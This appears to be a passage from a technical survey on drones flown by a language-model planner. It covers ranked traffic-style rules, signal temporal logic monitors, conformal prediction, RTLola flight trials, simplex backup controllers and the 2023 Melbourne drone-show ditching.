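Xiao and colleagues' program first looks for a flight that obeys every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the lowest-ranked class of rules, then the next class alone, then both together, and so on until it finds a feasible flight. With $N$ classes there are $2^N$ combinations, or 4,096 for twelve classes.

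Xiao and colleagues report that the inventors of rulebooks handled an incomplete ranking by listing every complete ranking compatible with it. The roof rules have only two, P-G-L-T and P-L-G-T, but ten rules with no ranking among them have 3.6 million. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, uses a known shortcut in which the planner adopts any one compatible ranking. This is mathematically sound, because the best flight under that ranking is also unbeaten under the original rulebook. But it can hide a decision, since the drone will wait by the neighbour's window if a programmer happens to list G before L.

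Other researchers turn the whole ranking into a single number, so that a planner needs to optimise only once or twice. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the reward

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \tfrac{1}{N}\rho_i \Big),$$

where rule 1 is the most important, $\rho_i$ is the robustness of rule $i$, and the step is 1 if the flight obeys the rule and 0 if not. The constant $a$ must be greater than 2, and the program scales each robustness to lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. With four rules and $a = 2.01$, obeying P earns about 16.3 points, G 8.1, L 4.0 and T 2.0. The three lower rules together earn 14.2, so they can never outweigh P. The second term, the average robustness, is too small to change this and only separates flights that obey the same rules.

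This reward ranks flights by which rules they break and largely ignores how badly they break them. A flight that passes the roofer at 9.9 m and breaks every other rule ranks below one that passes at 1 m but lands on time.

Halder and colleagues keep some of the severity. They sort each violation score into a small number of levels and give each rule its own group of binary digits in one large number. Suppose every roof rule has levels from 0 to 3, which takes two digits. The cost of a flight is then

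$$64\,P + 16\,G + 4\,L + T.$$

Suppose 5 s in the yard and a 20 s delay are level 1, a 40 s overrun and a 60 s delay are level 2, and a 4 m intrusion on the roofer is level 3. Flight A then totals 16 + 1 = 17, B totals 192, and C totals 8 + 2 = 10. C is preferred because it has the lowest total, which is the correct result when G ranks above L. The three lower rules together add at most 63, which is less than one level of P adds.

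### Evidence from road vehicles and from drones

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from road vehicles, and much of it from simulation. Censi and colleagues show plans for a Renault Zoe test car overtaking a stationary vehicle. The car crosses the lane boundary if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and passes the vehicle closely within its own lane if the order is reversed.

Veer and colleagues tested six ranked rules on a simulated road with a stationary car ahead. The planner changed lanes when there was a gap in the next lane, used the shoulder when another car blocked that lane, and stopped when its own car was moving slowly enough to do so. The ranking and settings were the same in all three cases. The planner first compared 7,776 rough manoeuvres and then refined the best one, which took about a tenth of a second altogether. It is not guaranteed to find the best plan overall,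 and it was given the other vehicles' future movements.

Halder and colleagues ran the largest test, with 12 ranked STL rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared their single-number method with the rule-by-rule method, using the same solver for both. The rule-by-rule version found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two produced nearly identical plans, but the rule-by-rule version took 4.9 s on average and the single-number version 0.38 s. The failure rate is partly due to the solver, which samples trajectories at random and must discard every sample that does worse on a higher-ranked rule than the best sample so far.

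They also ran the planner through one busy intersection from start to finish. The car pulled aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The planner predicted the motion of other road users by assuming they would keep their current velocity. They have yet to test it on a real vehicle.

Work on drones has used simpler rankings. Ping and colleagues' planner can relax a deadline but never obstacle avoidance, so in effect it has a ranking with two levels. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) encodes a model-aircraft safety code so that a program can decide whether to allow a flight. Each rule is either violated or not; for example, a pilot counts as "careless or reckless" if they have a history of violations. That is enough to refuse a takeoff, but it would not help a drone already in the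 air choose between A, B and C.

The driving results may not carry over directly to drones. Halder and colleagues' planner plans 3 s ahead, which is long enough to avoid a car but too short to enforce a 30 s limit on time near a window. A drone planner would have to track the time already spent there and plan much further ahead. A car can also usually stop and wait, but a drone uses up its battery while waiting. If flight C takes a little longer than predicted, the battery may run out and the drone may come down wherever it is, perhaps beside the roofer.

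### Strict priority or weighted penalties

The common alternative to a ranking is a weighted sum of the violation scores. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of 10 points for each metre inside the roofer's 10 m clearance, 5 for each second in the yard, and 1 for each second of loitering or delay. Flight A totals 45 points, B 40 and C 100, so the planner chooses B, which passes 6 m from the roofer. Raising the penalty for P to 100 points per metre gives A the lowest total. But a new flight that passes the roofer at 9.7 m and lands on time would total only 30, and the planner would choose it over A.

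The main disagreement is over whether that last choice is a mistake. Many people would rather have a drone pass at 9.7 m than trespass, a preference that weights can express but a strict ranking cannot. Halder and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs of scores, (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A lexicographic planner must choose the first. If the scores were for P and G, the drone would spend 98 more seconds in somebody's yard to stay one millimetre further from the roofer, a difference its sensors could not detect.

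Nobody knows how to set weights that work in every situation. Halder and colleagues report, from a review of earlier work, that good weights vary from one scenario to another, that people misread them, and that the scores usually need rescaling first. An engineer who tunes the weights on ten roofs can't be sure they will work on an eleventh. With a ranking, the engineer can at least state in advance which rules the drone will never sacrifice for lower-ranked ones.

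A tolerance is the most popular way to soften a strict ranking. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives every rule an acceptable level of risk $\gamma$ and replaces its score with

$$\max\{\text{risk} - \gamma,\; 0\}.$$

All flights below the threshold tie on that rule, and the lower-ranked rules decide between them. The engineer also chooses how to measure risk. Suppose a flight would pass the roofer at exactly 10 m, with a 5% chance that the roofer steps forward and causes a 4 m violation. The average violation is 0.2 m, but the average over the worst tenth of cases is 2 m. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the flight is acceptable by the first measure but 1.5 m over the threshold by the second.

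A threshold of this kind helps only if at least one possible flight stays below it. In an emergency, every option may exceed it, and then differences of a few millimetres again affect the ranking.

Ignoring differences in P of less than, say, half a metre can produce a cycle. Take three flights whose scores on P and G are (0, 20), (0.4, 10) and (0.8, 0). The second beats the first, because they are close enough on P and the second spends less time in the yard. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the 0.8 m difference between the first and third is too large to ignore, so the first beats the third and no flight is best.

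Halder and colleagues' fixed levels avoid cycles and apply at every severity, but they can separate violations that are nearly equal. If a level ends at 1 m, a violation of 0.99 m is grouped with one of 0.01 m rather than one of 1.01 m. Finer levels bring the planner back towards strict priority. In 10,000 simple test problems, the extra violation caused by the levels shrank steadily as the number of levels grew.

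Xiao and colleagues group rules into classes and apply strict priority only between classes. Within a class, they compare flights by the worst score, with all scores scaled from 0 to 1. If G and L share a class and 60 s counts as 1 for both, flight A scores 0.08 and C scores 0.67, so A wins. The engineer then has to justify only a few strict priorities, such as people before property. But scaling the scores within a class amounts to choosing weights, and a different scale could have favoured C.

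For the roof drone, it seems best to rank P strictly above G, L and T, with a tolerance of perhaps half a metre, and to compare those three by weight. A planner would then never send the drone 6 m from the roofer to save time, and it would not trespass to stay a few centimetres farther away.

### Who decides the order

In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, changing the ranking of the rules changed which vehicle the car hit. The car was moving at 9.5 m/s when, in the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. With all collisions ranked equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. With at-fault collisions ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed,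 because the vehicle there was on the wrong side of the road and the car's manufacturer would not be to blame.

Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not make such choices. Instead, they want national or global regulation, after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, with manufacturers deciding the rest. They put human safety at the top and consider all other priorities between groups of rules open to discussion. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups. Aviation would be no easier, since Sogokon and colleagues judge that formalising Britain's Rules of the Air in full is not practically feasible. Any drone rulebook would therefore contain only part of the law.

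The order can also come from data. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, starts from a default ranking of rule groups and swaps priorities one at a time to match people's judgements of sample trajectories. For a drone, the result would depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. Drone owners might consider loitering outside bedroom windows less serious than arriving late, but the people who live there probably would not. Because the owner chooses and pays for the drone, someone else needs to protect the neighbours' interests, which is a good reason to fix the rank of L by regulation too.

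### Legal exceptions

Law has its own ways of letting one rule override another, and an engineer can represent them in two places, one of which is inside the rule itself. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that adds layers of exceptions to a base rule. In its example, the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows a vehicle to cross with caution to pass a stalled one. If the law allowed emergency landings in private gardens, rule G could become "outside the yard, or with permission, or in an emergency", and a flight that used the emergency exception would have a violation score of zero.

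The other place to handle an exception is the ranking. The drone crosses the yard because P ranks above G, and the log still records 5 s of unauthorised entry. This is closer to the legal defence of necessity, in which a person admits breaking a rule but argues that it prevented a greater harm. A ranking also covers emergencies that nobody listed in advance, which a written exception can't do. Manas and colleagues suggest recording the reason with each violation, in the form "violated rule A to satisfy higher-priority rule B".

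Some exceptions change the ranking itself. In *ScenicRules*, progress may rank above road rules for an ambulance on duty, which can then drive against traffic. A police or rescue drone might similarly have a rulebook in which G ranks below T. Laws also differ in how mandatory they are, and *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American vehicle rules into four priority levels on that basis.

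Ranking rules in a rulebook does not make a violation lawful. A court would judge for itself which harm was greater, and it might ask why the drone took off with so little battery. A rulebook that compares only the flights available after the low-battery warning does not evaluate the decision to take off.

Investigators could still use a rulebook to examine what the drone did next. Xiao and colleagues propose a pass-or-fail test for recorded trajectories, in which a vehicle fails if a program can find a better trajectory from the same starting point. They acknowledge that the test is harsh, since even a slightly better alternative fails the vehicle, and suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation. The test also relies on hindsight, because the program knows where everyone went, while the drone had to choose between crossing the yard and waiting by the window before it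 could know when the roofer would move.

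## Checking rules while the drone is flying

Unlike a program that checks a complete flight log, a monitor on the drone has only the readings so far, and an STL formula usually covers later moments too. The monitor can report which rules the drone has already satisfied or violated, but preventing a violation also requires an estimate of what the drone will do next.

### Verdicts on an unfinished flight

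An online monitor gives one of three verdicts on a rule, which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) lists as true, false and unknown. The verdict is true if the rule will hold however the flight continues, false if it will fail however the flight continues, and unknown otherwise. For an "always" rule such as P (stay at least 10 m from any person), the verdict can become false at any moment but cannot become true until the flight ends. For rule T (finish within 5 minutes), the verdict becomes true as soon as the drone finishes, for example after four minutes. If the drone has not finished, the verdict stays unknown until the five minutes are up and then becomes false.

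Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, extended this idea to robustness. Their monitor computes the lowest and highest robustness the finished flight could still have. It uses the exact margin for each reading so far and the full range of possible margins for each future reading. It then applies the usual minimums and maximums separately to the lower and upper ends of these ranges.

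Suppose the drone can measure distances from 0 to 100 m. The margin for rule P then lies between −10 and 90 m. For a short flight with four readings, the interval narrows like this:

| Distances so far (m) | Robustness interval (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | −10 to 90 | undecided |
| 14 | −10 to 4 | undecided |
| 14, 12 | −10 to 2 | undecided |
| 14, 12, 9 | −10 to −1 | violated |
| 14, 12, 9, 11 | exactly −1 | violated |

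The verdict becomes "violated" as soon as the upper end falls below zero. It would become "satisfied" if the lower end rose above zero.

The interval is much less informative for rule L, which limits each stay within 15 m of the neighbour's window to 30 s. Suppose the first reading inside the line is 14 m, at second 100, and the drone then hovers 9 m from the window. The largest margin so far is −1 m, but the drone could still leave, so the upper end of the interval stays at 85 m. The interval for this visit is the same at second 129 as at second 101, even though the drone had to start leaving by about second 126 to avoid a violation. At second 130 the interval becomes −1 m, and the monitor reports the violation.

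This delay arises partly because the definition allows any continuation, including one in which the drone jumps from 9 m to 100 m between two readings. A monitor with a model of the drone's acceleration and top speed could exclude such jumps and report the violation at about second 126.5, when the drone can no longer cover the remaining 6 m in time. Even this report would come too late for an intervention to prevent the violation, because no possible flight would still satisfy the rule.

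A late but certain verdict is good enough for some purposes. Deshmukh and colleagues used such verdicts to stop long computer simulations once the result was settled, which saved 10–20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments. Chen and colleagues extended the intervals to rules on accumulated time. If a rule allows at most 60 s near the window in any ten minutes, the monitor can report a violation at the 61st one-second reading inside the line, before the ten minutes end.

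Intervals take more computing than plain verdicts. In *mstlo*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) timed both on a laptop, using a rule that a signal must drop within 100 s whenever it rises too high. An early yes-or-no verdict took about 0.3 microseconds per reading, and an interval took 469. A drone that takes ten readings a second has 100,000 microseconds for each, which is enough time to check one such rule. A small onboard computer would be slower, though, and might have to check a copy of the rule for every person in view. Thomsen and colleagues also require every time limit to be finite. For many formulas with an open-ended "always", the interval never narrows to anything useful.

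### Forecasting the next few seconds

The simplest way to get an earlier warning is to monitor a stricter rule. An alarm after 20 s near the window leaves six seconds before the drone has to start moving, and an alarm at 15 m from a person leaves some room to brake. But a 25 s visit, which rule L permits, would also set off the alarm. Predictive monitoring aims to warn only about visits that are likely to exceed the limit.

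Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, describe a method that works with any program that forecasts trajectories. It uses conformal prediction, the technique that Sundarsingh and colleagues applied to doubtful translations, to determine how far to trust the forecast:

1. Train the forecasting program on recorded flights.
2. Take $K$ other recorded flights for calibration. Cut each one off at the same time $t$, forecast the rest, and compute the rule's robustness on the forecast and on the real flight. The error is $R = \rho_{\text{forecast}} - \rho_{\text{real}}$, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
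3. Sort the $K$ errors and choose an acceptable failure rate $\delta$. Let $C$ be the $p$-th smallest error, where $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ and the brackets mean "round up".
4. In a new flight, forecast the rest at time $t$, compute the robustness and subtract $C$.

The result is a lower bound on the real robustness that holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$P(\rho_{\text{real}} \ge \rho_{\text{forecast}} - C) \ge 1-\delta.$$

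With 199 calibration flights and a failure rate of 5%, $C$ is the 190th smallest error. If the new flight resembles the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 200, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than $C$. This holds for any forecasting program, but an inaccurate one has large errors, which make $C$ large and the alarms frequent.

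Suppose $C$ is 3 m for rule P. If the forecast puts the drone's closest approach to the roofer at 15 m, the robustness is 5 m and the lower bound is 2 m, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the forecast is 12 m, the lower bound is −1 m and the monitor raises an alarm, even though 12 m satisfies the rule. For rule L, suppose the forecast at second 20 of the visit is that the drone will still be 9 m from the window at second 30. The monitor would then raise the alarm six seconds before the drone's last chance to leave.

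Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration flights and set the failure rate at 5%. The forecast error was within the bound in 96 of 100 test flights, and no flight that the monitor approved broke the rule. They also tested two controllers in a driving simulator, with only 200 calibration runs for each. The error was within the bound in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. One of the approved runs broke the rule about staying near the centre of the lane.

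A second version forecasts positions instead of robustness. It draws a circle of uncertainty around each forecast position and evaluates the formula on the worst case inside the circles. This version is more cautious, but it shows which part of a rule is at risk and when. To use it on the F-16, Lindemann and colleagues had to divide the 5% failure rate among all 200 time steps of the forecast, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights, compared with at least 19 for the robustness version. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses the same kind of worst case to trigger a safety override when the robustness is negative.

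### What the 95% covers

The 5% failure rate is a share of all flights, including those on which the monitor raises an alarm. In 1,000 flights, about 50 may have errors larger than $C$. If the monitor approved only 100 of these flights, those 50 could in principle make up half of the approved ones. The guarantee also covers only one check, made at a time chosen in advance. An engineer who wants 95% confidence across ten checks together can aim for 99.5% at each, which takes at least 199 calibration flights.

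A more serious limitation is that the guarantee assumes new flights resemble the calibration flights. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) show that even a small difference can break the guarantee. They calibrated a monitor on simulated F-16 altitudes with random noise of 3 feet and tested it with noise of 3.5 feet. The ordinary method fell short of its 80% target.

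Their correction requires a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two sets of flights. If the difference is at most 3 percentage points, the engineer in the roof example would use the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th. This larger bound restores the 95% guarantee but causes more alarms. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as the allowed failure rate, here 5 points, no finite bound exists. Zhao and colleagues estimated the difference for a simulated robot arm by comparing 800 runs from each setting, but a drone arriving at an unfamiliar house has no such runs to compare. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from data and needs only a limited set of runs from the new setting, which it uses to reweight the calibration runs.

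When a language model flies the drone, the forecast errors measured in the calibration flights depend partly on how that model behaves. If its supplier releases a new version that hovers longer or approaches people faster, the old errors no longer describe the new flights, and the monitor needs new calibration flights. Basing the forecast only on the drone's physical limits would avoid this problem but bring back the false alarms.

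Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes using language models to make the forecasts, for instance inferring that braking is likely after a pedestrian appears near a crossing. If the forecasts are unreliable, the monitor would return to ordinary verdicts on the readings so far. Those verdicts would still be correct, but for rule L they would again come too late. Ferrando presents the proposal as a vision, without experiments, and warns that a language model may be too slow for real-time use.

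### A stream monitor line by line

Much of the monitoring software on real drones uses stream languages such as RTLola. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, illustrate the language with a rule about average altitude. A close variant of their program is:

```
input alt: Float64
output mean_alt @1Hz := alt.aggregate(over: 60s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
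trigger mean_alt > 300.0 "Flying too high on average"
```

The first line declares a stream of altitude readings, which may arrive at any rate. The second line computes the average of the last 60 s of readings once a second. The third line raises an alarm when the average exceeds 300. Suppose a drone has been flying steadily at 290 m and jumps to 350 m. After ten seconds the average is exactly 300 m, and the alarm goes off one second later.

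The monitor needs to store only a sum and a count for each second of the 60-second window, so its memory use is fixed before takeoff at 120 numbers, whether the altimeter sends ten readings a second or a hundred.

The end of the second line sets the average to 0 if no readings have arrived for 60 s, so a dead altimeter can never trigger the alarm. To catch this failure, a separate rule can check that readings are still arriving. In their earlier work on DLR's helicopters, Baumeister and colleagues included a rule that raises an alarm if fewer than ten GPS readings arrive in three seconds.

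Schirmer gives a similar program that times how long a drone takes to reach its next waypoint. With the test reversed, it becomes an early warning for rule L:

```
input window_distance: Float32
output outside @1Hz := window_distance.aggregate(over: 1s, using: max).defaults(to: 0.0) > 15.0
output visit @1Hz := if outside then 0.0 else visit[-1,0.0] + 1.0
trigger @1Hz visit > 20.0 "Leave the window"
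```

The timer resets to zero if the drone was outside the line during the last second, and otherwise goes up by one. The default of 0 is the cautious choice here because the program counts missing readings as time near the window.

Small details of a trigger can change the rule. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) contains an obstacle alarm that goes off only if the aircraft is inside the distance limit and still getting closer. That may be sensible for a mast, but if rule P were checked this way, a drone hovering 6 m from the roofer would not set off the alarm.

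Two other tools, Copilot and R2U2, often appear alongside RTLola. NASA researchers and others developed Copilot, which Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020) describe in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*. R2U2 also came out of work at NASA.

| Tool | How engineers write the rules | How the monitor runs |
|---|---|---|
| RTLola | equations over streams, with averages and totals over measured time | as software, or as a circuit on a configurable chip (FPGA) |
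| Copilot | equations over streams, with libraries for several temporal logics | as C code with fixed memory and predictable running time |
| R2U2 | formulas in mission-time LTL, a close relative of STL | on unmanned aircraft, as separate hardware |

A monitor on separate hardware doesn't use the autopilot's memory or processor time. Baumeister and colleagues' circuits for DLR's helicopter each needed less than 600 bytes of memory and about 2 W of power at peak. One of them checked all 12 sides of a geofence at the same time.

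Compiling the monitor before takeoff makes it predictable but hard to change. Dutle and colleagues point out that a new rule for each flight requires generating new code and reinstalling the aircraft's software. They partly solve this by installing common rules in advance and filling in the numbers before takeoff. Thomsen and colleagues' library is more flexible because it can load a new formula or change a threshold while running.

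### Monitors in flight tests

The evidence from flight trials mostly covers rules about the aircraft and its position. None of the published trials by Volocopter, DLR or NASA tested a minimum distance from a moving person, a limit on time near a home, or a permission that somebody could withdraw.

Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, worked with the RTLola researchers for three years. Their test flights used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kg and has a range of 40 km. The team planned to test each monitor on recorded log files, in a simulation, in a simulation on the aircraft's real hardware, and in flight. Every monitor completed at least two of these stages, but not all reached a flight test. One monitor that was tested in flight identified the phase of flight, such as takeoff or landing, from rotor speeds and other sensor readings. It ran in the ground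 station and reported to the remote pilot, but could not intervene. The team also put a geofence monitor in the ground station that estimated how long it would be before the drone crossed the boundary.

Baumeister and colleagues' main lesson from the project was to keep the specification separate from the code that connects it to the aircraft. Data came from spreadsheet-style files in the first environment and over a custom network link in flight, and the hardware changed often. Editing the specification each time would have invalidated the earlier tests of its correctness, so the engineers rewrote only a layer that translates data into and out of the monitor.

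Schirmer's flight-path monitor ran on board a DLR drone during a mission with ten waypoints. The drone had to stay within 10 m of the planned path and come within 5 m of each waypoint in turn, taking no more than 30 s for each. It stayed on the path until the mission ended and it flew home, but the monitor detected that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came within 5 m of the last. This is evidence that a timer like the one for rule L works in flight, although it comes from a single flight and a rule about waypoints.

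Schirmer tested the geofence monitor mainly in simulation, because deliberately bringing down real aircraft is expensive. When a simulated gyrocopter crossed the boundary, the monitor cut its engine, and it was supposed to come down within a 1,200 m buffer. In a few runs with a strong tailwind of 12.4 m/s, the gyrocopter drifted beyond the buffer. The monitor had detected the crossing correctly, but the engineers had underestimated how far the aircraft would travel afterwards. Two fixed-wing designs with parachutes stayed within a 400 m buffer in every run.

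NASA's project is at an earlier stage, at least as Dutle and colleagues describe it. They call it work in progress and report no flight results. The project connects Copilot to ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drone flight. An operator writes a rule in restricted English, and a chain of tools translates it into temporal logic, then into a Copilot program and finally into C code. In the worked example, the drone must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft, and a violation alerts the operator.

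Newer trials have used temporal logic more directly, but on a small scale. In *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a drone in a 4 by 8 m room satisfied six STL rules during a 192 s flight. One rule required it to reach a valve within 35 s of a leak alarm and stay there for 10 s. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) used flights of a palm-sized drone to test a monitor that estimates the risk of entering a no-fly zone. An overhead camera system tracked the drone, and a householder's garden would not have such a system.

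Two experiments come closer to rules about people. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a rule limited a robot arm's speed near a human inspector, but the inspector stood at a fixed point. In the second experiment, Schirmer flew a six-rotor drone over mannequins to check a neural network that detects people in camera images. An RTLola monitor compared each detection with objects that a laser scanner had found in the previous 200 ms, and flagged any detection without a match. In the published examples, the monitor confirmed two correct detections and rejected a false one. It checked only the network's detections, so it would not have raised an alarm if the network had missed a person.

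## Switching to a backup controller in the simplex architecture

An early warning about rule P (stay at least 10 m from any person) helps only if the drone can still move away in time. In the simplex architecture, a simple backup controller takes over when the ordinary controller might otherwise bring the drone to a state where the backup could no longer prevent a violation. Basic physics is enough to find that limit for rule P. Choosing a manoeuvre that keeps the drone safe after the switch is harder.

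### One decision cycle

The architecture has four parts:

- The *untrusted controller* flies the mission. Here it is the language-model planner, with the code that turns its requests into speeds and headings.
- The *monitor* reads the estimated positions of the drone and the people around it, and computes distances and closing speeds.
- The *decision logic* chooses which controller's commands reach the autopilot.
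- The *backup controller* performs one simple manoeuvre, such as braking and backing away.

Engineers have to verify every part except the untrusted controller.

Suppose the decision logic runs five times a second. Each time, it uses the monitor's latest readings to calculate the worst position and speed the drone could reach before the backup controller takes effect. If the backup could still follow every rule from there, the logic passes the planner's command through unchanged. Otherwise, it disconnects the planner and the backup flies the drone.

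The calculation allows for any command the planner might send. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots with this architecture, treats the untrusted controller as a black box, so the engineer needs to know only the range of commands it can output.

### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains only the states from which the backup controller can still keep every enforced rule. A state here includes speeds as well as positions. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is outside the set because, although it has not hit anything yet, it can no longer avoid a crash.

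Let $S$ be the states in which no rule is broken, $R$ the recoverable set and $T$ the delay before the backup can take effect. The untrusted controller may stay in charge only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Every state the drone could reach within $T$ is in $S$.
2. Every state it could be in after exactly $T$ is in $R$.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) states the same pair of conditions for systems with several controllers. Together they require that the drone can still recover after one more step under an untrusted controller.

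For rule P, suppose the drone has a top speed of 8 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and the total delay is 0.5 s. Most of that delay comes from software timing. The drone may have to wait a full interval for the next check, and the backup, which runs on its own timer, may need another interval to issue its first command. SOTER therefore looks ahead by two check intervals. With a check every 0.2 s, that accounts for 0.4 s of the delay and leaves 0.1 s for the sensors and motors.

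If the drone is flying straight at someone who is standing still, it covers $8 \times 0.5 = 4$ m during the delay and $8^2/(2 \times 4) = 8$ m while braking. The switch must therefore come at a distance of

$$10 + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 + 4 + 8 = 22 \text{ m}.$$

This relies on the autopilot enforcing the 8 m/s limit. If the planner could keep accelerating the drone at 4 m/s² during the delay, the drone would reach 10 m/s and need 17 m to stop, so the switch would have to happen at 27 m.

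People also move. The stop takes 2.5 s, including the delay, and someone walking towards the drone at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in that time. The switch then has to come at 25.75 m. (Errors in the estimated distance add more, as a later section explains.)

Speed has a large effect on these distances. At 2 m/s, the drone could come within about 13 m of the same walker before the backup had to take over. A planner that slows down near people can therefore work much closer to them. A later section covers guards that slow the drone gradually instead of switching controllers.

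### Why hovering fails

In the calculation for the walking person, the drone stops exactly 10 m away. If the backup then hovers and the person keeps walking, the drone violates rule P immediately, and one second later the distance is 8.5 m. Switching earlier only postpones the violation, by ten seconds for every extra 15 m.

So no starting distance is recoverable if the backup only hovers and people may walk for as long as they like. The backup has to keep moving after it has stopped the approach. If it goes on accelerating backwards at 4 m/s², the drone matches the walker's speed 0.375 s after coming to rest, and the walker gains only another 28 cm. With $w$ for the walking speed, the switching distance becomes

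$$10 + (v+w)T + \frac{(v+w)^2}{2a} = 10 + 4.75 + 11.28 \approx 26.03 \text{ m}.$$

Those 28 cm are enough to protect the walker as long as the drone has battery charge and free space behind it. But if the person might run at 5 m/s, the switching distance rises to about 37.6 m, which would rule out most of the roof inspection whenever anybody was in the garden.

The recoverable set also depends on the free space behind the drone, because the backup controller has to satisfy all the enforced rules at once. If the yard is behind the drone when the roofer approaches, retreating would break rule A (no entry before permission). If retreat is the only backup, that state is outside the recoverable set, and the decision logic should have prevented the planner from flying there with the roofer so close.

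This can prevent a conflict between rules, although it sometimes puts parts of the roof off limits. It doesn't help if someone steps out of a skylight 6 m away. The drone is then outside the recoverable set even though the planner made no error, no guarantee applies, and a rulebook is needed to determine which rule takes priority.

### Choosing the manoeuvre

Each of the usual backup manoeuvres is unsafe in some situations:

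| Manoeuvre | Suitable when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | the danger is a fixed boundary | a person keeps approaching, a private window is close, the wind is too strong or the battery is low |
| Return home | the route is clear and the battery can cover it | people, walls or the yard lie on the route, or other drones are returning too |
| Retreat | one person approaches across open space | a second person, a wall, the yard or the window is behind the drone |
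| Climb, then hover | everyone is on the ground or the roof | branches or cables are overhead, or the battery is low |
| Land | the ground below is clear | a person, water, a road or the yard is below |

Climbing suits the roof drone well. At 25 m above the ground, it is under its 30 m ceiling, and nobody on a two-storey house can come within 10 m of it. It is also more than 15 m from the neighbour's bedroom window, so it can wait there without breaking the 30 s limit on lingering. However, climbing from 6 m to 25 m at 3 m/s takes more than six seconds, so the drone would have to retreat and climb at the same time. Some laws, such as the European rule for subcategory A2, also forbid waiting above people.

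A backup controller that returns a vehicle home needs enough energy for the trip. Phan and colleagues designed one for a small ground rover that drives back to the last charging station when its battery runs low. They calculate the switching point from a guarantee that the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out. The rover's normal steering controller doesn't provide that guarantee, so when the mission planner switches to its backup, the steering has to switch too. They call this *coordinated switching*. A drone that flew out with a tailwind could not rely on the same guarantee, because the flight home would use more energy.

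A drone cannot stay in the air safely forever because its battery will run out, so SOTER's battery backup lands it while enough charge remains. The backup takes over if the remaining charge, minus the most that any commands could use before it acts, might not be enough to land from the greatest height the drone has reached.

### The Melbourne light show

A drone light show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023 shows how all the backup options can become unsafe at once. The 500 drones took off from a wharf to perform over Victoria Harbour, and 427 ended up in the water, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

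When errors began to multiply, the pilot ordered the swarm to loiter, which means to hold position, and most drones were still in that mode when the ground station lost contact with them. They had a wind limit of 8 m/s, and the wind over the harbour reached 18.5 m/s. Flight logs show motors at full throttle and drones tilted by up to 53°. The drones did not have enough thrust to hold their position and stay up, so they sank into the harbour. The investigation's summary attributes most of the descents to "failsafe modes", but its detailed findings show that only some drones were trying to land or return, so an emergency landing mode that ignored the water does not explain most of the losses.

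The alternatives were poor too. A mass return to the wharf would probably have caused collisions, because the drones flew about 1.5 m apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. The landing mode took a drone straight down into the water. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, where they would automatically try to fly back and, if that failed, switch off their motors.

The best time to intervene was before the swarm left the wharf. About 20 s after the launch command, the ground station showed a wind speed of 9.9 m/s, already above the limit. The crew did not know the display existed, and the software gave no alarm. Decision logic that compared the reading with the limit could have stopped the show about half a minute before the drones set out over the water. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alert.

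The recoverable set therefore has to account for wind. If a tailwind halved the roof drone's braking to 2 m/s², the switching distance for a person standing still would rise from 22 m to 30 m. Decision logic that still used 22 m would let the drone come within 2 m of the person.

### Handing control back

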